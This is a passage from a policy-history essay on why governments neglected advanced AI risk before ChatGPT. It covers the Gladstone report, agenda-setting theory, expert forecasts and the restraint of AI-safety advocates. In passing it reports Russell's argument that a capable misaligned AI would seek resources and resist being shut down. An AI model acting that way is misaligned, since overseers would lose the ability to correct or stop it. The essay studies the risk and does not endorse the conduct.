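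No public evidence shows that the Gladstone report led to either programme. The programmes do suggest that the bureau kept the parts of advanced AI risk that resembled its older work. Securing a laboratory against thieves is similar to guarding a nuclear site, and controlling a model that can design toxins is similar to controlling chemical weapons. Misalignment, which the fund had named in 2022, has no equivalent in that older work, and neither programme's title mentions it.

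### How far to trust the account

Everything known about what officials told the Harrises in 2021 comes from the Harrises, who had a commercial interest in the story. Their company, Gladstone AI (2024), described itself in a press release as a for-profit business that drew most of its revenue from government. A story in which officials accept the danger but do not know who should handle it is good publicity for a firm that trains officials. The same release quotes Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who credited Gladstone with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI "well before the release of ChatGPT". Bunnell confirms that the company was talking to senior people early, but does not say that his department passed the problem to anyone else.

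The State Department confirmed much less than the brothers claimed. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a department official told CNN it had commissioned the report but stressed that the contents did not represent the government's views. The report's first page carries the same disclaimer. Governments often attach such wording to outside work, so it does not prove that the department rejected the findings, but nobody can cite them as American policy. The public notice independently establishes the bureau, the date, the sum and the interest in misalignment.

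Jeremie Harris has also told the story in two ways. In the TIME version, the brothers found a bureau that had the responsibility. He told GZERO that they "happened upon a team" that recognised the importance of ever larger models. The bureau's mandate was decisive in the first version, but a few persuaded people and some luck were decisive in the second. Both could be true, but the difference matters because persuaded people in another office might also have found money.

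An official who thought the argument was weak could also say "That belongs to another team" to end the meeting politely, without debating scaling laws with the Harrises, who were both physicists. The Harrises could not reliably tell such a refusal from a real lack of authority, and no official has publicly given their own account of the briefings.

Critics of the 2024 report focused on its authors and methods. VentureBeat reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed to Edouard Harris's online remark that the paperclip scenario was "a very deep and interesting question". William Falcon, the head of an open-source AI company, dismissed the claim that open-source AI could cause extinction as "very silly". Falcon had a stake in the issue, since the authors wanted to restrict open models. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned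 AI threat report* (2024), found "a lot of hype" but also real threats.

One of the most striking figures in Gladstone's report deserves suspicion. Laboratory staff whom Gladstone questioned put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. As Egan noted, Gladstone itself called these estimates informal and probably biased.

Beall's next job raised another question about neutrality. He had left Gladstone to run Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that he launched on the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the group was independent, that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, and that the department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". These criticisms give readers reason to doubt the recommendations, but they have less bearing on whether officials in 2021 sent the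 brothers from office to office, a common experience for people who bring a new subject to a large government.

### How issues reach the agenda

Political scientists have long studied why governments ignore a subject for years and then take it up quickly. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, policies and politics develop largely separately, in what he called streams. An issue moves when somebody joins all three during a short period of opportunity, a "policy window". Applied to advanced AI in 2021, his account gives this picture:

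- **Problems.** Officials notice a problem through a worsening statistic, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. Advanced AI had caused no deaths and appeared in no official statistic. The main indicator was a curve of falling prediction error, which few people in government followed.
- **Policies.** Specialists need a proposal that looks workable before the window opens. Whittlestone and Clark's plan for government monitoring was one, but it appeared only in August 2021. For preventing loss of control, nobody had a tested method that an agency could require.
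- **Politics.** A change of administration often opens a window, and President Biden took office in January 2021. But he had campaigned on the pandemic, the economy and climate change, and no organised group of voters was asking for action on AGI.

The Harrises were what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and money in promoting an idea and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem that officials already have. They attached their idea to the problem of weapons of mass destruction. Kingdon's scheme also fits the chip controls of October 2022, when all three of his streams were in place. Officials saw China's military progress as a problem, the Commerce Department had a working system of export licences, and both parties wanted to be tough on Beijing.

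In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy can go for long periods with little change. A small group of agencies, committees and interested companies usually runs a policy area, and its members share a favourable picture of what the policy is for. They respond to new information with small adjustments. Policy changes suddenly when outsiders spread a different picture and bring the issue to institutions the group does not control. American nuclear power policy was stable while the officials who ran it presented the technology as cheap energy. Opponents then took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees, where safety mattered more, and orders for new plants collapsed in the 1970s.

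In 2021 the people who ran American AI policy worked mainly on research funding, defence and competition with China, and they saw AI as something the country needed more of. Gladstone got further at the nonproliferation bureau partly because its staff thought of powerful technologies as dangers to contain. But Baumgartner and Jones's theory is better at describing such episodes than at predicting them. An observer in 2021 could have used it to predict a long wait and then a rush, but not whether the rush would come in one year or thirty.

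Governments often take up an issue after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that pushes the issue onto the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland added that such an event is rare, does harm or shows that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 met all these conditions.

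Nothing in AI did so before ChatGPT. The closest case involving misuse came in March 2022, when researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had switched their AI system from avoiding toxic molecules to seeking them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment gave weapons specialists something concrete to discuss, but the researchers had made none of the substances and the public hardly noticed. A useful warning is even less likely for loss of control, because in the worst version of the argument the first unmistakable event comes too late. In 2024 Allen made a similar point about American policy, telling TIME that he did not expect a ban on large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock".

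### The competing crises

Senior officials were dealing with other crises. When President Biden took office, Covid-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day. On 10 August 2021 OpenAI opened its improved Codex model to developers, and five days later Kabul fell to the Taliban. The White House spent the rest of the month on an airlift that evacuated more than 120,000 people from Afghanistan. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the first week of April, when Google announced PaLM and OpenAI showed DALL·E 2, governments were responding to the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha.

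A president or a national security adviser can deal with only a few urgent matters at once, and any of them would have taken priority over a memorandum about an AI system that did not exist. Those priorities were sensible, since a minister who set aside the evacuation of Kabul to discuss AGI would have neglected her duties.

But crises at the top do not occupy a whole government. Baumgartner and Jones stressed that specialised offices can work on thousands of subjects at the same time, while leaders take up a few in turn. On 6 October 2022 President Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which must have been among the parts of government most concerned with that danger, put its AI study out to tender less than three weeks later. The competing crises explain why presidents and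 ministers did not lead on advanced AI, but they do little to excuse the lack of a ten-person team. The war in Ukraine also continued through 2023, when governments did take up AI.

### Whether the missing office was a cause or a symptom

Governments can create offices quickly when leaders want them. President George W. Bush announced an Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and formally established it less than three weeks later. The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, within weeks of the first national lockdown. On this view, governments were slow to act on AI risk, and had no office for it, because no leader thought the risk important enough.

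Some officials also already had a remit broad enough to cover advanced AI risk, including the senior director for technology and national security in the Biden White House. Britain's 2021 AI strategy even made the Office for AI responsible, at least on paper, for coordinating work on long-term safety. If the lack of a responsible office had been the main obstacle, Britain should have moved well ahead of the United States before ChatGPT, but it did not.

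The bureau's own pace supports the same conclusion. The Harrises say it first heard from them in late 2021, so even an interested office with suitable money took most of a year to advertise a small study. The report arrived sixteen months after that. Ordinary procedure explains some of the delay, but a government that thought the matter urgent would have found a faster way.

Defenders of the institutional explanation can reasonably reply that leaders learn what is important largely from offices. Officials responsible for a subject write briefing papers, ask for a budget, and remind each new minister that the problem exists. If no office is responsible, officials in twenty departments can all agree with a visitor who raises the problem, but none of them will send a paper to their superiors. Low priority and the lack of an office then reinforce each other, even if the first caused the second.

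Asteroids show how much a small office can do about a risk that leaders rarely think about. NASA had spent years looking for dangerous ones and opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. On 26 September 2022, a month before the State Department advertised its AI study, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Astronomers did have an advantage over the people who worried about AI, because in July 1994 telescopes around the world had observed fragments of a comet striking Jupiter, some of which left dark marks as large as the Earth.

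## The case that officials judged the evidence reasonably

The delay can be defended on the grounds that officials had heard of advanced AI risk, took expert advice on it and sensibly ranked it below other concerns. This differs from the explanations so far, which all treat the delay as a failure.

Some officials knew the argument well. Jason Matheny, whom the White House hired in 2021, had published a paper on human extinction in 2007. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, quotes his remark that policymakers "may not plan far beyond current political administrations". An administration that employed Matheny could hardly have been unaware of the argument, so its inaction may have been a considered choice.

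The case for that choice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most experts thought AGI was decades away.
2. Existing AI was certainly doing harm, and its victims needed help now.
3. The policies that would help against AGI were, for the time being, almost the same as the policies that would help against existing harms.
4. Governments therefore needed no separate policy for advanced AI.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If it is true, officials should do the same things whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred. If it is false, the first two premises justify waiting only if governments would also get enough warning to act later.

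### What official advisers concluded in 2016 and 2017

The fullest official statement that general AI was far off is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2016 in the last months of the Obama administration. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, issued it after five public workshops and 161 written comments. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades". In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer wrote that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

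The council described the worst case, in which people could no longer understand or control machines and humanity might go extinct. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they already had, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities.

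The council had reason to be cautious because earlier predictions about AI had been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. An official who knew that record could reasonably discount new predictions of the same kind.

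Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was very worried about AGI and had sent the White House its own comments, approved of the resulting report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" and quoted its advice to invest in longer-term research.

Three months later the Pentagon received a blunter answer from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. The Pentagon had asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON answered that, generally speaking, they had not, because the enormous recent progress had come one domain at a time. JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed", and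 advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest. The group had also heard from someone on the other side of the debate, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later helped to write to the NSCAI. He briefed them in July 2016 on the prospects for general intelligence.

JASON also quoted the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose panel of prominent researchers had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". The panel for the study's second report, published in September 2021, judged that the field was still far from fully general AI, though it noted progress towards systems that carry skills from one task to another. It did not include loss of control among the pressing dangers it discussed, which were excessive faith in technical fixes, a statistical approach to justice, disinformation,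 and discrimination in medicine.

These reports show that officials asked good people and got a fairly consistent answer. But the White House letter was more confident than the survey the council cited. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the median answers as a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points gives this chance by 2036, the end of the letter's 20 years:

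10% + 40% × (14 / 18) ≈ 41%

People don't normally call a 41 per cent chance "very unlikely". The council could have defended a lower figure, since only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might have expected it early. Yet the council also noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin toss. That record is a reason to distrust both promises of AGI by a certain date and a 20-year forecast that it won't arrive.

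### What AI researchers expected in 2022

Better evidence arrived four months before ChatGPT. AI Impacts, a small group that studies the long-term future of AI, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Their combined forecast, reported in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The survey defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

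The group's 2016 survey gave a date of 2061. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put similar questions to researchers in late 2019 and got 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). So an official who polled the field in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, would have heard almost the same date as in 2016. This strongly supports the first premise.

The answers about danger support this case much less. The median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent gave at least 10 per cent, while a quarter gave zero. The median had also been 5 per cent in 2016. That is hard to reconcile with JASON's remark a few months later that most computer scientists considered claims of such a threat uninformed, since people who think so do not usually give the threat a 5 per cent chance.

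AI Impacts also showed respondents a short argument by Russell that a capable system with slightly wrong goals would seek resources and resist being shut down. Of those who answered, 58 per cent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other AI problems, and 40 per cent thought it less valuable. Many researchers thus saw it roughly as defenders say officials did, as a serious problem that could wait. However, 69 per cent wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

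People who worried about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster would fall from 48 to about 8 per cent. The answers also depended heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the account of the next survey in the series, reports that the 50 per cent date was 2164 when the researchers asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. An official could honestly have quoted either date, though they are more than a century apart.

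Even with an accurate forecast of when AGI would arrive, officials would not have known when the danger would begin. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level or reasoning generally. For example, a model that excelled at designing pathogens would pose such a threat even if it could do nothing else.

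### Doubts among people who followed the subject

Ozzie Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, asked why governments seemed unconcerned that several companies openly said they were trying to build AGI. He posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worried about AGI. He wrote that if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal, he would expect attention, "but with AGI, crickets". He assumed that governments thought the companies' claims were marketing.

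Some of the replies came from people who knew the technology and shared the governments' doubts. A computer science student who had worked in data science wrote that everybody they knew expected progress as usual, and that GPT-3 was "a cool NLP algorithm", not a sign of a coming world takeover. The student noted that DeepMind was valued at only $400 million in 2014, but a week later cited as evidence on the other side that Anthropic had raised its first $124 million without a product. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought transformative AI was several decades away and expected governments to pay more attention as it came closer. When other people posted the question on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most commenters called AGI a pipe dream.

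Jackson Wagner compared AGI with other grand plans of the time, such as colonising Mars, replacing national currencies and producing almost free energy from nuclear fusion. Another reader replied that fusion's long history of failure had probably made officials reluctant to say they believed in it. Officials do hear many promises of revolutionary technology, most of which fail, and they cannot investigate each one from scratch.

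Greg Colbourn objected to the whole line of thought, citing an estimate of more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He asked what people would do if they heard that aliens had the same chance of landing within 15 years. David Manheim answered that governments with reliable data about aliens would respond "by fighting about it and commissioning studies".

A few dozen volunteers on a website cannot show how common any view was. Their doubts are still informative because this group was unusually willing to believe in AGI. Manheim also warned that outsiders could not see what agencies did in private. His warning was reasonable, since the Harris brothers say they found a receptive audience at the State Department's nonproliferation bureau at about that time.

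### How "decades away" looks from 2026

A decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly, and it would be unfair to blame an official in 2021 for not knowing how ChatGPT would change expert opinion. Later surveys show how much it changed. The December 2024 results did not appear until September 2026 and come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

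| Survey carried out | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation | Median chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* records that the researchers brought the first date forward by 12 years between the first two surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, later said that researchers "thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If leading researchers misjudged the pace this badly, it's hard to fault officials for trusting them.

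The forecast that the technology was "decades away" has not failed. The 20 years in the White House letter run until October 2036, and the researchers surveyed in December 2024 still gave the technology a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2042. But few officials would have expected that by 2026 anyone could buy access to systems that wrote working software, answered professional exam questions and carried out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

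In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 22.3 per cent said it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 52.4 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and defined AGI more loosely than AI Impacts did, so it mostly shows how much the answer depends on what people mean by AGI.

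The advisers of 2016 and 2017 were more clearly wrong about how general AI might be reached than about when. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that attempts to reach it by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway". JASON expected the methods behind the boom, mainly deep learning, to affect AGI "only modestly". Both judgements were reasonable at the time, but they needed another look by the middle of 2020, after OpenAI used deep learning to build GPT-3, a general-purpose model. The NSCAI's January 2021 forecast of "decades away" was still defensible because most of the field agreed, but the old reasons for it had weakened.

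### Putting certain harms first

Existing automated systems had harmed people who could identify the harm and the agency responsible, while nobody could name a victim of AGI. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A year later, the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account.

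Some critics argued that talk of AGI took attention away from the problems AI was already causing. The researcher Kate Crawford made this argument about superintelligence in the *New York Times* in 2016. One reply to Gooen described the view as widespread among people who worked on AI policy, and added that anyone who raised AGI risked seeming opposed to the public interest. Officials who cared about their reputations had a reason to avoid the subject, whatever they thought of the arguments.

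Readers often place *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) in the same camp. In it, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that large language models join words using patterns in their training text, without any reference to meaning. They warned about the energy used in training, the prejudices models absorb from the internet, and people's readiness to see understanding where there is none. The paper became famous partly because Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. She said the company fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation.

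"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" weakens the case for worrying about AGI, because a machine that only repeats patterns is unlikely to outwit humanity. But the paper also urged developers to weigh the costs before building larger models, document their data, and explore research that did not depend on ever larger models. An official who took this advice seriously would have had to find out who was training the largest models and what they planned next, which people worried about advanced AI also wanted officials to do.

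The claim that AGI drew attention away from existing harms is also hard to support from the public record of these years. The White House devoted its main AI document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, to existing harms, and no government took staff away from such work to study loss of control. Putting present victims first is a good reason to spend most of the budget on them, but a weak reason to have nobody working on loss of control.

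### Whether the policies were really the same

In 2016, governments had largely the same policies to consider whether or not officials took AGI seriously. Hiring people who understood AI and paying for safety research would have been sensible either way. The most impressive systems played board games or labelled photographs, and no company had a general-purpose model for a government to inspect. By 2022, the policies that made sense for a government that took AGI seriously had begun to differ from those that made sense for one that did not.

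| Policy | Value against harms from existing AI | Value against advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hire technical staff | High | High |
| Pay for research into why models fail | High | High |
| Check hiring tools for discrimination | High | Low |
| Protect models against theft | Some | High |
| Keep track of who is training the largest models | Low | High |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities during training | Low | High |
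| Decide in advance what would justify halting a training run | Very low | High |

The first two rows support the council, but an agency that concentrated on existing harms would have had little reason to reach the last three. It would also have started too late in a model's life. A regulator can usually test a hiring tool when an employer is about to use it, but a system that might escape control could escape before anyone sells it.

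The policies could even conflict. The council wanted more federal money for AI research, and it quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, who said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. This was good economics if fears about AGI were unfounded, but if they were justified, faster progress would leave less time for safety research before the danger arrived. The right amount of support therefore depended on the question the council had set aside.

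The council made one exception to its claim that the policies were almost exactly the same. It recommended research on how to manage the challenges of longer-term capabilities, which is worth funding only if those challenges might be real. This research was the part of policy that mattered most to people who feared AGI.

### Whether a small chance was enough

A defender can still reply that governments do not act on every remote danger. Many risk management systems treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median answer in the 2022 survey was far below that level. It was 5 per cent, which amounts to about 0.3 per cent for each five years if it covers the rest of the century.

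Experts gave much higher figures later, but no such figures existed in 2021. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. Most of the panel worked on AI risk or governance, and some had put themselves forward.

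A risk can justify monitoring companies even if it is too small to justify restricting them. Ten analysts at the top of the main federal pay scale in 2022 would have cost about $1.8 million a year, or perhaps $3.5 million with offices and support. Five years at the higher figure would have cost about $18 million. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so the team would have covered its cost by saving two lives.

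If the true chance of extinction over those five years was one-hundredth of the survey's figure, or 0.003 per cent, the expected number of deaths in a country of 330 million people would still be about 10,000. The team would break even if its work reduced that risk by one part in 5,000.

Officials are right to be wary of this kind of arithmetic, because it can justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. It also assumes that monitoring the risk would lead to something useful. But the probability used here was based on the median answer of several hundred specialists and allowed for a hundredfold error, and the cost was tiny by the standards of a national government.

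The strongest evidence that monitoring was reasonable comes from the National Science and Technology Council. It decided that AGI should have little effect on policy, but recommended that a subcommittee follow AI progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. It also asked industry to tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. The subcommittee already existed, and it included members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

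The council had also asked researchers how officials would know that general AI might be approaching. Their answers fell into three groups:

- A single system would succeed at broader and less structured tasks. The example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- Researchers would find one method that did the work of several older ones.
- Researchers would solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The council imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

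Nobody had built the housecleaning robot by 2022, but GPT-3, which could take up new tasks without further training, was a strong candidate for the second and third milestones. Under the council's advice, somebody should have told senior officials in 2020 that two of the three warning signs might have appeared, but no such report has become public.

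## The case that the people who were worried held back

People who saw GPT-3 as a warning sign could have told ministers, legislators and voters themselves, without relying on a White House subcommittee to report it. Many later said they chose not to because they expected a public warning to do more harm than good.

The plainest admission comes from Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI. He agreed that many people in the field, MIRI among them, had made a "conscious effort" over the years not to turn AI risk into "a front-and-center political issue". He said this in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The discussion was about *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a worldwide stop to large training runs. A commenter complained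 that world leaders had never known the debate existed. Bensinger thought this too strong and listed ten counterexamples, including the White House report of 2016.

Bensinger knew MIRI from the inside, and his remark was an awkward admission to make to readers who wanted action. However, he was describing an effort to avoid publicity. His remark is weaker evidence that anybody kept the argument from governments, because an advocate can avoid publicity and still brief officials in full. The Harris brothers, for example, were raising misalignment with officials in 2021.

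### The reasons for restraint

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI were not trying to slow it down. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio, he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was like this, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Four months later, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) summarised Alexander's reasons for caution, added others she had heard, and disputed most of them. Grace led AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of researchers. Her essay appeared three weeks after ChatGPT but drew on conversations from many months before.

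Alexander's analogy helps to explain the fear of alienating AI researchers. Safety researchers often worked in the laboratories and needed them to take their work seriously, so a campaign for regulation would have looked like a betrayal. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expected such a campaign to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

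Grace replied that AI researchers presumably did not want to destroy the world either, and that many already thought the risk was serious. She also thought the supposed cooperation was one-sided, since safety people kept quiet while the laboratories kept building AI. She added that if a campaign would damage friendships, people outside the safety community could run it. People whose friendships and salaries depended on the laboratories also had a personal reason to think silence was wise.

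A second fear was that warning officials about AGI would start a race to build it. An official who heard that AGI might give its owner enormous power, and might also escape control, could believe the first claim and discount the second. Alexander also worried that a campaign in the United States would mostly slow American companies, or the most careful ones, and let somebody worse take the lead.

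Grace analysed the race as a game between two players, who could be countries or companies. Building AI costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed, which costs each player ten units. The expected return from building alone is therefore:

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

Grace set p at 50 per cent, which gives a player these expected results:

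| Player's choice | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player then does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold off. On the same figures, building is always better if p is below 45 per cent and never better if p is above 90 per cent. An official who accepted the median answer of 5 per cent in the 2022 survey of researchers would build regardless of what the rival did.

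That makes the fear of starting a race look well founded, but Grace made up the figures to illustrate her point, and in the game destruction is no worse than defeat. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would no longer be worthwhile once p passed about 8 per cent. She concluded only that nobody should assume the world was in an arms race.

Silence was also a poor way to prevent a race with China, because the NSCAI was already urging one without any help from people worried about AGI. Alexander later played down his own version of the worry. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) in December, he judged the effect of AI safety on the race with China "too small to matter".

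Advocates also worried about bad rules. Nobody in 2021 knew what a dangerous model would look like, so a law might have defined it wrongly, and agencies and companies would then have built their routines around the mistake. *Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related objection, that government limits would only change where progress happened and who controlled it.

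Grace answered that a rule does not have to be clever to slow down a whole field. One of her examples was a vaccine against strep A bacteria. She wrote that American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example supports her point that governments can restrain a valuable technology for decades. It also supports the people who feared premature regulation, because a rule that lasts 30 years and does such harm is what they had in mind.

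The fourth fear was partisanship. If one American party adopted AI risk as its cause, the other might reject it, and each new president could undo the last one's work. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a more recent post, draws this lesson from climate change, where activists took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans saw climate action as part of a package they disliked. Politicians who raised AI risk could also expect ridicule. Hillary Clinton wrote in her 2017 memoir that meetings in Silicon Valley had alarmed her about AI, and that her staff feared she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa.

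The network around AI safety entered electoral politics once before ChatGPT, but mostly left AI out of the campaign. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at Oxford and at CSET, ran for Congress in Oregon. A political fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn campaigned largely on preventing pandemics, and lost the Democratic primary in May with less than a fifth of the vote. Money for a loud campaign was evidently available, but the result gave little encouragement to run one on AI risk, a less familiar subject.

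These reasons don't fully explain how little discussion there was. Grace described a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI and thought people were looking for reasons to dismiss the idea. She found this odd in a field willing to try to design a safe superintelligence. She also warned that she saw only her own corner of the field and that things might be different in Washington. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, which looks back after a year, cites some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb". On 6 April 2023, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *Is it time for a pause?* that slowing AI was a much more mainstream view than it had been six months earlier.

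### MIRI changes its mind

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), MIRI had spent most of its time on alignment research and on outreach to people who might do it. In December 2020 it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan. Until shortly before the 2024 update, it had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, so its restraint did not involve holding back a political strategy that it thought would work.

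In 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" MIRI's new top priority.

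Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained that the institute had lost hope in alignment research and become more hopeful about politics. The public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article, for example, was TIME's most visited page for a week. In a note to the same document, one staff member disagreed and wanted MIRI to focus on technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and lab managers. This person expected influencing labs to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

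MIRI's surprise suggests that it had underestimated its audience. But it met that audience in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which Bourgon credited with widening what people were willing to discuss. MIRI had run no comparable campaign in 2021, so nobody knows how the same article would have been received then.

### The quieter route into government

Other people who worried about AI went to Washington as experts rather than campaigners. In 2017 Jason Matheny told a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit". He said even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence, according to George Magazine's *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*.

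CSET, which Matheny later founded, became the main base for this approach. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all its money, starting with a $55 million grant, and had given it $97 million by the end of 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). This was a large sum for a new think tank, and it paid for work on chips, China and the technical workforce as well as the briefs on AI safety.

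Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside organizations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

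Fellowships brought in junior people. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised a technology policy programme that offered training and a paid placement in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, ran a similar scheme, though most of its fellows started after ChatGPT was released.

Matheny is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the advocates lacked access. He had published on human extinction, and before he joined the White House he was one of the NSCAI's fifteen commissioners. Yet the commission gave AGI only a short passage. The public record does not show whether he argued for more and lost, judged that his colleagues would not accept more, or helped to add the late call for value-alignment research. But having a well-informed person on the commission was not enough to get advanced AI risk into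 the main recommendations.

### The complaint of too much influence

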